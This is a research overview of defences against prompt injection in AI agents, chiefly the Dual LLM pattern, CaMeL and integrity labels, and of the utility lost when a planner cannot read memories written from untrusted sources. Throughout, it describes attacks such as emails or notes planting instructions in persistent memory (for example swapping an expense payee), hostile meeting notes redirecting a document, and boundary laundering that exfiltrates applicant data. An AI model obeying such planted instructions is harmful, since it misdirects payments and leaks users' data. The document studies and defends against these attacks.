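# What AI agents lose when their planner cannot read memories written from untrusted sources

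## What is a privileged planner, and why is it kept from reading some memories?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a large language model choose the actions. The model receives a request and a description of its tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can run, such as searching an inbox, reading a web page, sending an email, or making a payment. Agents usually work in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes formally. The model selects a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model chooses its next step based on the longer conversation. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer.

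The user's request, the developer's instructions and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of text, and nobody has a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream while ignoring them in another. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in content that the agent will read later, an attack called prompt injection. In an example from Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, someone sends an email telling an assistant named Marvin to delete all of the recipient's mail. The recipient asks Marvin only for a summary, but Marvin has permission to delete mail and will do so if the model follows the email's instructions.

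Developers can train models to resist such instructions or add detectors that look for them, and newer models resist known attacks far better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 injected tasks on each of several undefended models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues more generally that a detector with a 99% success rate fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The designs described below assume that any model reading hostile text may obey it, and they use ordinary software to limit the consequences.

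### Persistent memory

Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have it. It can include a user's preferences, facts about colleagues, house rules for a recurring report, or notes on how an earlier task went. Often the agent itself decides what to store, based on a conversation that may include emails and web pages.

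In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent imports a note containing an instruction to name a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and it saves the instruction as a default rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent writes one that is complete and in good order but names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. An email can plant an instruction in the same way. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Trojan Hippo attack, instructions from one crafted email still took effect after 100 ordinary sessions. By then the email is no longer in the conversation, and the user has little reason to connect it with what the agent is doing.

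*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) defines this cross-session form as an attack in which the attacker's influence persists in stored state, enters the model's context in a later session, and then pushes the agent's behaviour toward the attacker's goal. The influence can persist as a paraphrase in the agent's own words. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that hostile external content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store made-up facts about the user, and that these facts could later affect which tools an agent used.

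### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison's 2023 proposal splits the agent's work between two models. A privileged planner decides which tools to call and in what order, and it may read only trusted text, chiefly the user's request. A quarantined reader, which has no tools, handles emails, web pages and other text from untrusted sources, meaning any channel whose content an outsider can influence. A controller sits between the two models and is conventional software with no language model.

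Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller passes the request to the planner, which instructs the controller to fetch the email and assign it to a variable, `$VAR1`. The controller stores the email's text under that name without showing it to the planner. The planner then instructs the controller to have `$VAR1` summarized. The controller swaps in the email's text, sends it to the quarantined reader, and stores the reader's summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planner instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller prints the summary on the user's screen. The planner has seen only the request and the two variable names. Each name is an opaque reference, which lets the planner pass a value to a tool without seeing it.

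If the email contains an injection, the reader may well obey it, but the worst the reader can do is return a bad summary. Willison insists that this summary must never reach the planner either, since text from a compromised reader can carry the injection with it. He allows an exception when the reader's job is to sort text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then safely pass it to the planner. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it adds complexity and makes the experience worse for users.

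### Control flow and tool arguments

The Dual LLM pattern protects an agent's control flow, meaning which actions it takes, in what order and under what conditions. It does much less to protect tool arguments, the values supplied to a chosen action, such as the recipient of an email or the date of a booking.

Willison learned the difference from a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, and he recounts its main example. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The planner can lay out every step without reading the notes: find them, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. But the quarantined reader extracts those details, and an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address. The agent then follows the plan exactly but sends the document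 to the wrong person.

Simpler designs have the same weakness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan-then-execute pattern in which the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then sending the boss one email. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third action, but it can still rewrite the whole body of the email.

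### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning, is the system that the DeepMind paper proposed to close this hole. Its planner turns the user's request into a program. For the request "find Bob's address in my last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting", the program might look like this:

```
message = fetch_latest_email()
bob = ask_reader("Which address is Bob's?", message, returns=EmailAddress)
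send_email(to=bob, subject="Tomorrow", body="A reminder that we meet tomorrow.")
```

The planner writes all three lines before anything runs, using only the request and the tool descriptions. An interpreter, software that executes a restricted subset of Python, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email on the first line. On the second, it gives the email to the quarantined reader, which must return something in the form of an email address. On the third, it prepares to send the reminder.

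Meanwhile the interpreter attaches capabilities to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these as records of where a value came from and who may read it. The value `message` came from an email, and `bob` depends on `message`, so it carries the same origin. The subject and the body came from the planner. Before each tool call the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the arguments and their capabilities and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for `send_email` might allow known contacts and send any other address to the user for approval. If the email tricked the reader into returning the attacker's address, the attack should fail at this check. A policy can also use the record of who may read a value to block an email whose contents the recipient has no right to see.

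CaMeL protects control flow through the fixed program and tool arguments through the policies, so the second protection is only as good as the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the first protection control-flow integrity, meaning that execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may still choose among branches that the plan already contains. If the program includes the line "if the email mentions a cancellation, delete the event", a hostile email can trigger the deletion, though it cannot add a payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also points out a gap in how CaMeL tracks values. When an untrusted condition decides whether a variable changes, and the variable stays as it was, CaMeL does not mark the variable as affected, even though its value now reveals something about the condition. The design also cannot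 complete some legitimate tasks, because the planner commits to a program early and cannot adapt it to what the email says.

### Integrity labels

Information-flow control, an older branch of computer security, offers a compact way to state what these systems enforce. An integrity label marks a piece of data with whether an untrusted source could have influenced it. Costa and colleagues use two labels, **T** for trusted and **U** for untrusted, and one rule for combining them:

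T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ gives the label of anything computed from both inputs. If either input is untrusted, the result is untrusted, even if that input is harmless. In an ordinary agent, once an email enters the model's context, everything the model produces afterwards is labelled U, since nobody can tell which parts of the context shaped the output. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the Dual LLM pattern as a way to stop untrusted data from tainting the planner's context.

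FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses such labels to show the planner trusted tool results and hide the others behind variables. A tool call and its arguments can carry different labels, so a policy for a tool that sends messages can require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient be trusted, while letting the text of the message come from a web search. FIDES also labels data by how much information it can hold. A yes-or-no answer extracted from an untrusted page gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so a policy may accept it but reject free text. This generalises Willison's exception for fixed categories.

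### What memory does to the separation

In the examples so far, the planner's inputs are easy to classify because the request comes from the user and everything else arrives through tools. Memories are harder to classify. Agents commonly retrieve them at the start of a task and add them to the context from which the model plans. A system that treats its own memory store as trusted will show them to the privileged planner too.

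An agent can follow the Dual LLM pattern exactly and still expose its planner, the model the pattern is meant to protect, to untrusted content through memory. Suppose the agent processes a supplier's email. The quarantined reader writes a summary, and the software saves it to memory without showing the planner the email or the summary. Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the software retrieves the summary and adds it to the planner's context as background. The planner then reads anything the email's author managed to get into the summary.

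*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a financial forecast from an attacker's document on day 1 and copies it into a report on day 4. FIDES does not detect the connection because its labels last only as long as the session, so the retrieval and report on day 4 look ordinary. A label that lasted across sessions could have stopped this.

Saving a label with each entry helps only if the label carries over when the agent rewrites the entry. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attacker who plants only pieces of an instruction, spread over several sources, and waits for the agent to combine them in a summary of its own. A system that records only who wrote each entry will correctly list the agent as the summary's author, but that record won't show that the instruction came from the attacker's sources.

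Peters-Gill and colleagues showed the same kind of failure between agents. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies: a coordinator, an agent that read a database of job applicants, and an agent that could send Slack messages and emails. The database contained an injected request to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents ran the same programs they would have run without it. Then the coordinator pasted its summary of the database into its instruction to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the instruction as its user's words and wrote a program that included an extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every attack that got past CaMeL in their wider benchmark. They did not test memory, but they warn that conversation history kept between calls may contain material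 from untrusted sources and should stay out of later contexts. A memory store is a similar boundary between an earlier session and a later one. Das and colleagues likewise count the Dual LLM pattern and information-flow control among the defences that leave persistent memory exposed.

### Evidence that memories change tool choice

How much this matters depends on how strongly retrieved memories affect what agents do. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) measured this effect by testing what it calls memory control-flow attacks. The researchers took 36 tools from each of two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave each tool a "safe" and a "risky" version. The system prompt told the agent to prefer the safe version. A message then asked the agent to store a lasting preference for the risky one. The researchers rebuilt the agent with an empty conversation,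 so that only memory could carry the preference over. They then gave it an ordinary task, such as drafting a polite reply, and logged its tool calls.

Across GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials. Another version of the test used workflows with a required order, such as a payment that needs risk and identity checks before the money moves. A stored preference for a faster flow made the agents skip or reorder steps in 52.8% to 69.4% of these trials. Agents with no injected memory, or with a harmless one, never deviated. Adding 100 harmless memories to the store barely helped, as the agents still followed the malicious one in at least 91.7% of trials. When a summariser condensed each message before storage, the preference survived only 61% to 64% of the time, but it took effect every time it survived.

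The researchers also tried a defence that still let the planner read the text. They stored developer rules and user preferences separately and told the model that the rules always override the preferences. This cut the rate below 10% in three of the six combinations of model and framework, but the rate stayed between 58.3% and 100% in the other three.

The near-perfect attack rates should be discounted somewhat. In the published examples, the injected text is phrased as the user's own request to remember a preference, and the base prompt tells the agent to follow stored preferences, so an agent that complies is doing what its developers asked. The harmless control memory told the agent to use the safe tool, which was already the default, so the zero in that condition is weak evidence. The study therefore shows little about how easily an email could plant such a preference, and *Hidden in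 Memory* is the better source on that question. The study does show that a retrieved memory can determine which tool an agent calls, even against the system prompt, and personalization depends on memories having that influence.

### The rule

These results suggest a strict rule that the planner may read a memory only if no untrusted source could have influenced it, which in the notation above means only memories labeled T. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds a memory system around a closely related rule. Its protected planner sees values that the user typed or that the user (or a verifier acting for the user) confirmed, and it holds everything else as opaque references. Trust here depends on where a value came from, so a value the user typed is trusted even if it is false. As Willison noted, a user who pastes in text from a hostile page defeats the scheme.

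Jiang and colleagues concede that blocking all influence from untrusted memory would also block legitimate tasks whose next steps depend on what the agent recalls. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) finds the same obstacle within a single session, where a Dual LLM agent cannot follow a task's steps if they are written in untrusted data. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation. The obstacle is broader with memory because the label depends on a memory's history, not its content. If a user types "I always want an aisle seat", the planner may read the sentence in every later session, but it may not read the same preference, however accurate, if the agent worked it out from two years of airline confirmation emails.

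## Which memories must change the plan, and how much do they help?

A planner can book the right seat without knowing which seat the user likes, so hiding an aisle-seat preference from it costs very little. Other memories help only if the planner knows them before it writes the plan. Take the request "book my usual for the London trip", and suppose the agent holds three memories that bear on it, all of which came from emails and web pages:

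- The user takes aisle seats, judging by two years of airline confirmations.
- The user wants the agent to ask before it buys anything non-refundable, judging by email threads about lost fares.
- The last London booking failed because the airline's site wanted an approval number from the company's travel desk.

An agent that can read all of this might write the following program, in which `request_approval` contacts the travel desk and `ask_before_booking` stops the program if the user declines:

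```
flight = find_usual_flight(to="London")
approval = request_approval(flight)
if not flight.refundable:
    ask_before_booking(flight)
book(flight, seat="aisle", approval=approval)
```

The seat preference fills a tool argument. The planner could write the opaque reference `$SEAT` instead of `"aisle"`, and the steps would be the same for someone who prefers the window.

To ask the user a question when it is needed, the agent must have a condition in its plan, an `if` followed by the question. Some users want this, while others would find the question a nuisance, and a planner that cannot read the memory of a user's preference cannot determine whether to include it.

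The lesson from the failed booking adds a new step to the plan. Neither the request nor the tool descriptions suggest contacting the travel desk, so a planner without the lesson leaves out the second line and the booking fails again. An opaque reference does not help, because it can only fill a slot already in the plan.

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, further distinguish tool arguments that specify what the agent does, such as a destination or a date, from those that specify how, such as a flight class or a price range. The first kind changes with each request, but the second tends to stay the same for one user, so those are the arguments a memory can supply.

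A coding agent uses memory in the same ways. A memory of where a repository keeps its log files fills in a path. A memory that the maintainers want to approve changes to the public interface adds a condition, and a memory that the last schema change broke the build until someone regenerated the client code adds a step. Such memories often come from a mix of sources. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes a memory plugin for the coding agent Claude Code that collects user prompts, the agent's responses, the paths of modified files and error output from failed commands. A language model then condenses this into short entries. If any of the error output came from an untrusted source, the strict rule would hide the resulting entry from the planner, even if most of it restates what the user typed.

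### How well can a planner do without the store?

Under the strict rule, if the request and the trusted memories stay the same, the planner must produce the same plan for any two untrusted stores. If the planner makes random choices, it must produce each plan with the same probability for both stores.

Now suppose that the store has one of K possible contents, all equally likely, that each calls for a different plan, and that nothing else the planner reads tells them apart. Suppose also that the plan has no branches. Let qᵢ be the probability that the planner writes the plan that suits content i. The rule keeps each qᵢ fixed whatever the store holds, and together they add up to at most 1 because the planner writes only one plan. Its chance of success is therefore

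(1/K)·q₁ + (1/K)·q₂ + … + (1/K)·q_K ≤ 1/K

A more capable model does not raise this limit, since the missing information is in nothing that it can read.

This limit depends on its assumptions. A plan can avoid it by including all K alternatives and using a hidden value to select one at run time. If some contents are more likely than others, the planner can plan for the most likely one. For example, when 80% of users want to be asked before a non-refundable purchase, a plan that always asks suits 80% of them. The planner can also ask the user what to do, which gets the information from a trusted source but interrupts the user.

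Suppose that memory determines the plan in 20% of an agent's tasks and that K is 4. An agent that reads its memories perfectly could get all of those tasks right, while a planner that cannot read them gets at most a quarter right. The loss is 0.20 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.15, or 15 points of benign utility.

Real agents do not use their memories perfectly. If memory matters in a share d of tasks, and the agent succeeds at those tasks at rate s with memory and rate b without it, losing memory lowers its overall success rate by d × (s − b). On a benchmark of ordinary tasks, the overall gain from memory equals this product, so studies that run the same agent with and without memory give a rough idea of how much the strict rule could lower the success rate. These studies probably overstate the loss, because they remove every memory, including any that the planner could safely read.

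### Personalization

Memory helps most when the agent only has to answer a question about the past. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions about long conversation histories, once with no history and once with passages retrieved from it by a plain search. On LongMemEval, a benchmark with many questions about facts from earlier chats, retrieval raised accuracy from 9.0–17.6% to 72.2–90.0%, depending on the model. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests preferences that users only implied, accuracy rose from 20.9–28.5% to 36.2–48.7%.

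The researchers also tested eleven dedicated memory systems, which store the history in forms such as summaries, extracted facts or graphs. On LongMemEval, every system scored below the plain search with all three models, but far above the models' scores with no history. Some systems lost evidence while rewriting the history, and others kept it in a form that the search failed to find.

These memories came from conversations between users and assistants, and they changed only answers. A Dual LLM agent should be able to keep most of the gain because its planner can write the same short plan for every such question: search the store, have the quarantined reader answer, and display the result.

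The same holds when the memories include outside text. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) built a test where software invents facts about a fictional user and a model writes the chats and emails that convey them, and here too the memories changed only answers. The best of five memory designs answered 96.8% of the questions correctly with three weeks of history and 93.2% with nine. At three weeks, giving the model the entire history worked at least as well.

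Results are weaker when the agent has to act on what it knows about the user. *HabitusMem* (2026) tested a memory system that infers beliefs about a user from the interaction history. With two models, the system answered 53.7% and 48.4% of personalized questions correctly, against 46.0% and 39.1% for plain retrieval. On VitaBench 2.0, where agents use tools to complete personalized tasks, it scored only 13.1% and 12.8% on the all-success measure. Putting the full history in the model's context gave 13.0% and 11.0%. Even a profile containing the user's true preferences did not ensure success, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in carrying out the tasks.

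Yoon and colleagues tested more narrowly how well memory fills in missing tool arguments. Their benchmark has 4,695 requests, such as "Book a flight for my trip", that leave out details the user would care about. The agent has to work these out from the user's earlier dialogues and tool calls. In one case the user has never booked a flight, but has booked a cheap restaurant, toured a free attraction and rented a compact car, so the agent should infer economy class.

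When the request gave no other clues, five models that read the full history averaged 35.3 out of 100 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Three common memory systems did worse. Yoon and colleagues then had a model propose a general preference and check it against the user's past behaviour before storing it, which raised the average to 60.6. The score was 77.6 when the needed value had appeared repeatedly in the history and 32.3 when it had never appeared.

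The comparison is with full history, so it does not measure how much memory helps compared with having none. But it shows that an agent may have to infer a preference before using it. Most of the missing arguments are choices from a short list, such as a flight class. A quarantined reader could infer the preference and pass it to the tool without showing it to the planner.

### Preferences about when to ask and when to act

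The habit of asking before a purchase is harder to separate from the plan. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such preferences with a benchmark called MemPABench. It covers 14 aspects of how a user wants help, including how much the agent explains, when it asks for missing information and when it acts on its own. Each of the four simulated users has one preferred setting per aspect for work and one for personal life, and the two sometimes differ.

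The agent goes through 99 sessions with each user over four simulated months. The users never name a setting and only react to what the agent does, for instance by objecting to a reminder they did not ask for. The researchers then run short tests in which the agent must pick a setting and can access its earlier conversations only through memory. They ran the whole benchmark with four models and four memory systems. They also tested each model under two other conditions, one with no memory and one with the correct setting written in its prompt.

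| What the agent had | Correct choices, average over four models |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Memory with retrieval (three systems) | 49.9–50.0% |
| Memory file read in full | 59.2% |
| The correct setting in the prompt | 99.0% |

Random choice scores 45.2%, which fits the 1/K limit for a K between 2 and 3. Models without memory do slightly better, presumably because their defaults suit some of the users. Knowing the preference adds almost 50 points, but the best memory system gained fewer than 10. If one task in five depended on such a preference, hiding the memories would lower the overall score by about 2 points with that system and about 10 with a perfect one.

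Retrieval failed because the systems searched for text that resembled the current request, so they mostly returned earlier tasks on similar subjects rather than the user's reactions to how the agent had behaved. Li and colleagues used two models to check whether the agents saw a relevant preference before choosing. They did in 7 of 334 cases with the three retrieval systems and in 60 of 111 with the memory file. In one case study, all the stores held a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but the agent saw it only with the memory file.

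The memory file also caused errors, because agents applied a user's work preferences to personal tasks, or the reverse. When the two sets of preferences differed, agents with the file got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. The file did help agents keep up with changes. They chose correctly both before and after a user changed a preference in 25.4% of cases with the file and 11.2% without it.

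Preferences about actions were harder to get right than preferences about wording, whichever memory the agent had. Without memory, agents did worse than random choice on action preferences. These include the preferences a privileged planner would most need to know, so a planner relying on its defaults could score below even the 1/K limit for these users.

The results come from only four users, whom the researchers modelled on television characters, and the 95% interval for the memory file's gain runs from 3.9 to 15.6 points. The evidence for each preference comes from the user, but the memory systems receive tool calls and their results along with the user's messages. A model condenses all of this into the memory file, so a single untrusted tool result could prevent the planner from reading any of the file.

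### Lessons from earlier tasks

A lesson like "contact the travel desk first" helps only if the planner can read it, and agents usually write such lessons after reading web pages, error messages or other people's code. Three studies show how these lessons work and how much they help.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge after each task whether the attempt succeeded, without access to the right answer. The model then writes a few short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the most relevant items and adds them to the agent's system instruction. The strict rule forbids adding them there, because they come from the agent's runs on websites and code repositories.

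In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe ACE, a method in which an agent builds up a playbook of strategies, warnings and reusable code. One model attempts the tasks, another extracts lessons from the successes and failures, and a third turns the lessons into short entries that ordinary software merges into the playbook. The lessons come from the agent's own runs and from signals such as whether its code executed. They tested ACE on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications that includes email and a file system.

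In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) condensed each of 300 earlier bug-fixing runs into about 270 tokens of text covering where the fault was, what caused it, and how the agent fixed it and checked the fix. They first removed the tool results but kept the agent's own text, which can still paraphrase anything the agent had read.

In all three studies, the memories changed what the agents did. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, except for AppWorld, where it gives an average of four completion rates.

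| Study | Tasks | Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | WebArena (websites) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| | SWE-Bench Verified (code) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | AppWorld (applications) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.5 |
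| Chen and colleagues | SWE-ContextBench Lite (code) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.9 | 27.6 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5 | 39.4 |

The gains in ReasoningBank are moderate but consistent, and agents with memory also needed fewer steps. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successful attempts, and 49.7% with lessons from both successful and failed attempts. The model that judged whether attempts succeeded was right 72.7% of the time on these tasks, but simulations with judges between 70% and 90% accurate gave similar results. Other ways of storing past runs did less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a method that saves successful workflows scored 40.8% on WebArena, slightly below the score without memory.

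ACE produced the largest gain, 17.1 points. Part of that gain came from a warm-up on separate training tasks, without which the score was 56.1. The method also depends on good feedback. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two financial benchmarks, where the playbook changes answers rather than actions, and withheld the correct answers during learning. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on a calculation benchmark but fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on a benchmark for labeling items in financial documents.

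In *REM*, the 2.7-point gain from memory was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but memory cut the cost per task by 17%. When the researchers instead gave agents ordinary summaries or full transcripts of earlier runs, the agents fixed 22 to 24 of the 99 bugs, compared with 23 in a matching run without memory. Supplying the most relevant earlier run directly made no difference. The form of the memory therefore seems to matter at least as much as finding the right one.

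The result for Opus 4.8 fits least well with the view that agents need to read memories of past tasks. Chen and colleagues tested five models. The three weakest gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points from the condensed text, while the two strongest lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points across the different memory conditions. The researchers' explanation is that a strong model would have found the bug anyway, and reading about a different bug interferes with its reasoning. If that is right, keeping such memories from a strong planner would not hurt its performance on tasks of this kind. However, they ran most of the models only once on 99 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

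Other studies of coding agents also point to small or missing gains. *VibeMemBench* (2026) compares runs that differ only in memory. In 11 of its 12 combinations of a coding model and a memory system, the model did no better than it did with memory switched off, according to *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026). That paper also tested memory within a single task. When the software shortened a conversation that had grown too long, it reminded a Gemma 4 agent of the last finding from its code search. The reminder made no measurable difference.

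In *Stratum*, Sehgal and Panahandeh (2026) found a large effect on a narrower measure, whether a coding agent could identify the file responsible for a bug. An agent given the memory that a different model had written in an earlier session succeeded in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for an agent with only a retrieval tool. The experiment covered eight bugs, and finding the right file does not guarantee that the agent could fix the bug.

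Outside coding, results depend heavily on the task and on what the agent stores. He et al. tested four memory methods on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. On web tasks, distilled strategies could beat simply retrieving the most similar past runs, but on tool-use tasks several methods did worse than this retrieval. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents did not consistently learn from their own failures across environments, and that poorly matched examples could hurt their performance.

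*Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a full record of a past run had a net effect of −26.1 on hard cases, while distilled advice from the same run had an effect of +3.3.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents act on an earlier intention at the right moment, as a plan with conditions requires. Adding lessons from completed episodes raised the lead of the paper's system over its best rival on the PM-Bench benchmark from 1.94 to 3.90 points. Those lessons drew on evaluation feedback that the rivals did not receive, so the gain of about 2 points reflects the feedback as well as the memory.

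### Memory in a deployed coding assistant

The best evidence from everyday use comes from GitHub's Copilot, in which several agents write and share memories about a repository (GitHub, 2026). In one example, the code review agent learns the repository's logging format, and the command-line agent later uses that knowledge to find the right log file and the relevant timestamps. Copilot also stores preferences that a user has stated or implied (GitHub, *copilot memory* documentation). GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) that individual subscribers on those plans would get the feature automatically.

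GitHub compared agents with and without memory on real work. Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview* reported that developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) when it had memories and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on code review comments rose by 2% with memory. GitHub gave p-values below 0.00001 for both differences.

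The gain of 7 points in merged changes is larger than any that Chen and colleagues found for coding, and it comes from real users. But the company was evaluating its own product, and a merge shows only that a developer accepted the change. The benchmark studies mostly test whether an agent can fix a bug, whereas developers may also reject working code that ignores the repository's conventions. Memory could help more with following conventions than with finding bugs, which would explain some of the difference.

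In a separate test, GitHub measured code review on past pull requests after filling the store with too many memories from abandoned branches, to imitate a bad case. Memory still raised precision by 3% and recall by 4%, according to a copy of GitHub's post on enggist.

Each of Copilot's memories cites the code that supports it, and an agent checks the citation before using the memory. When GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code, the agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the entries. The check guards against outdated or false memories, but it does not establish who could have influenced the cited code, so in a repository that accepts contributions from strangers, a memory can match the code and still carry the label U.

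## What do the losses reported for CaMeL and the design patterns measure?

Most studies of memory let the agent read everything it has stored. The published losses from hiding data from a planner come from other experiments, in all of which the agent starts each task with no memories from earlier sessions. Some of that evidence also applies to memory, depending on why the tasks failed.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

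The best-known figures come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a Slack team and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue by planting text in emails, files or web pages. An agent's benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks it completes when nobody is attacking it. The DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL reports a benign utility of 77% for CaMeL (67% in the paper's first version) and 84% for an undefended system. On a typical task, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary tool-calling agent.

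*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, a fair description of a 7-point loss. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses from a later rerun of the original code, with its original policies, on the 57 tasks in the banking, Slack and travel suites.

| Model | Undefended | With CaMeL | Loss in points |
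|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 50.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 29.8 |

The average loss is 36 points. All five models are small or inexpensive and probably write worse programs than the largest ones. The researchers also left out the workspace suite, which has 40 of the 97 tasks, because many of the agents could not handle its long documents. Even if CaMeL lost nothing on those 40 tasks, the average loss over the whole benchmark would be about 21 points, three times the DeepMind figure.

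The losses vary widely between suites. Every model lost between 48 and 76 points on the Slack tasks, while GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing on the travel tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user's request leaves to outside content, which helps explain the gap. The user states the action and all of its details in 13 of the 20 travel tasks, but in none of the 21 Slack tasks. In 18 of the Slack tasks, the user names the action but leaves some detail, such as a recipient, to whatever the agent reads.

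An opaque reference should be able to supply a missing detail of that kind, so the fixed plan probably doesn't explain most of the loss. Only 4 of the 57 tasks let outside content determine which action to take, and failing all four would lower the score by 7 points. Much of the rest presumably comes from programs that mishandle data they cannot inspect, and from policies that block a call because an argument came from an untrusted source. The study does not measure these causes separately.

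Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results come closer to isolating the effect of the fixed plan. They used AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates industrial maintenance questions to four specialised agents. They removed 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, which left 112. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

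Most of the failures occurred because the coordinator committed to a program before seeing any data. In several other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby machine or period instead. The coordinator's program did not check for this and continued with the wrong data.

Stronger models seem to lose less because they anticipate more problems. In one published run, the user asked which sensors on a chiller were relevant to compressor overheating. Fable 5 wrote a program that fetched the list of sensors from one agent and passed it to another for matching. If the second agent returned an error, the program would repeat the request without the list. A planner can prepare for problems it has reason to expect, and a failed call to another agent is easy to expect.

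CaMeL's planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because the program it writes must extract values from that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output to every tool, as the CaMeL team had done in the original tests. They regard this as a modest, one-time job. That seems right for a calendar or a bank account, where every record has the same fields. Describing the output is harder for a store of free-text memories. A developer can tell the planner that the store returns text, but not that the store holds a lesson about one airline's website, or that the lesson calls for an extra step.

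### A benchmark where every task needs replanning

AgentDojo contains few tasks that would expose this weakness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A more typical task is to pay the bill in a named file. The agent can predict both tool calls from the request, one to read the file and one to send the money.

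Failing all six tasks would lower the AgentDojo score by 6.2 points, so the benchmark cannot measure a larger loss of this kind, however common it is in practice. This kind of loss could even make up most of the 7-point gap in the DeepMind paper. If the undefended system solved those six tasks as often as the others, and CaMeL solved none, they would account for about 5 of the 7 points.

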